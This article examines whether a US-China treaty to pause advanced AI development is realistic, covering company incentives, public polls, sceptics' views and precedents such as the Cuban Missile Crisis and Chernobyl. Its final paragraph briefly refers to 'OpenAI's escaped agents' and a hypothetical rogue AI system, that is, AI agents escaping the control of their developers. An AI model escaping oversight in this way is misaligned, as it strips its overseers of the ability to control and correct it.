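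Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. This cooperation could one day help track chips under a moratorium. For now it protects the American lead in AI, and China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed groupings.

Companies have their own reasons not to stop alone. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history, eleven days before it announced its delay, and its new shareholders will expect growth. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A rule that bound everyone would remove much of that disadvantage, and might help the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, a critic who co-founded a video start-up, argued in a reply to Amodei quoted by Freedom Bunker that rules written for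 companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. He also asked who would control the regulator.

### Public opinion

Americans have favoured caution in polls for years. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80 per cent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026.

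People in China appear to view AI more favourably than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. However, the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and the question was about products, not superintelligence.

American voters may soon have more effect. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift. Some Democrats want to go well beyond Amodei. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress could restrict American companies, though overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Only the president can negotiate with China, and a treaty would then need the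 approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

### Whether a treaty is realistic

Supporters of a treaty can point out that most objections are about rivals. American officials fear that China would continue, Chinese officials fear that a slowdown is a trick to keep them behind, and companies fear losing customers to one another. A verified halt that covered everyone would address the American officials' and companies' fears, and it could address the Chinese officials' fear if it came with access to existing AI or an end to some export controls. Both governments already say that humans must stay in control. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 while they were still enemies, because each thought an unlimited race would leave it worse off.

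thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. The question is a good one because Amodei has two other objections, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely. A perfect treaty would leave both untouched. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in the second, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time.

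Sceptics can reply that governments have barely taken even the small steps open to them. Two months after agreeing on an incident channel, the United States and China had not got it working. A moratorium would require them to open their data centres to inspection, give up the models they expect to matter most and trust equipment that engineers have not finished. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to hold talks.

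On the evidence of late 2026, the sceptics are right about the near term, since neither leader wants a halt and neither country has much reason to move first. The sceptics' case is weaker for several years ahead because it rests largely on what the two governments currently believe about the danger, and those beliefs could change quickly.

### Whether a shock would change minds

Some advocates expect a frightening accident to produce the agreement that argument has not. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and on the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that fatal mistakes with military AI will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to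 reconsider". He wants governments to prepare before then.

The crisis made both leaders more willing to compromise, but their governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and they banned only the tests they could already detect from abroad. The arms race also continued. The Soviet Union had backed down partly because it had fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and within about a decade it had built up a larger number.

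An AI disaster might also be less clear than the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same danger at the same time and knew who had caused it. A rogue AI system might damage only one country, which could suspect the other of an attack. If the cause was plainly one company's carelessness, its rivals could say that their own models were safe. A display of what AI can do might even speed up the race, just as the launch of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 led the United States to expand its missile and space programmes.

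The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 may be a closer precedent. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it, but they did not agree to stop building reactors. The response to OpenAI's escaped agents has been similar so far, with short pauses by companies and an unfinished warning channel between governments. A much worse accident could lead to a stronger response, but leaders in a hurry would probably choose from measures that were already available. The negotiators of 1963 could draw on years of work on monitoring, and nobody has yet finished the equivalent work for AI chips.
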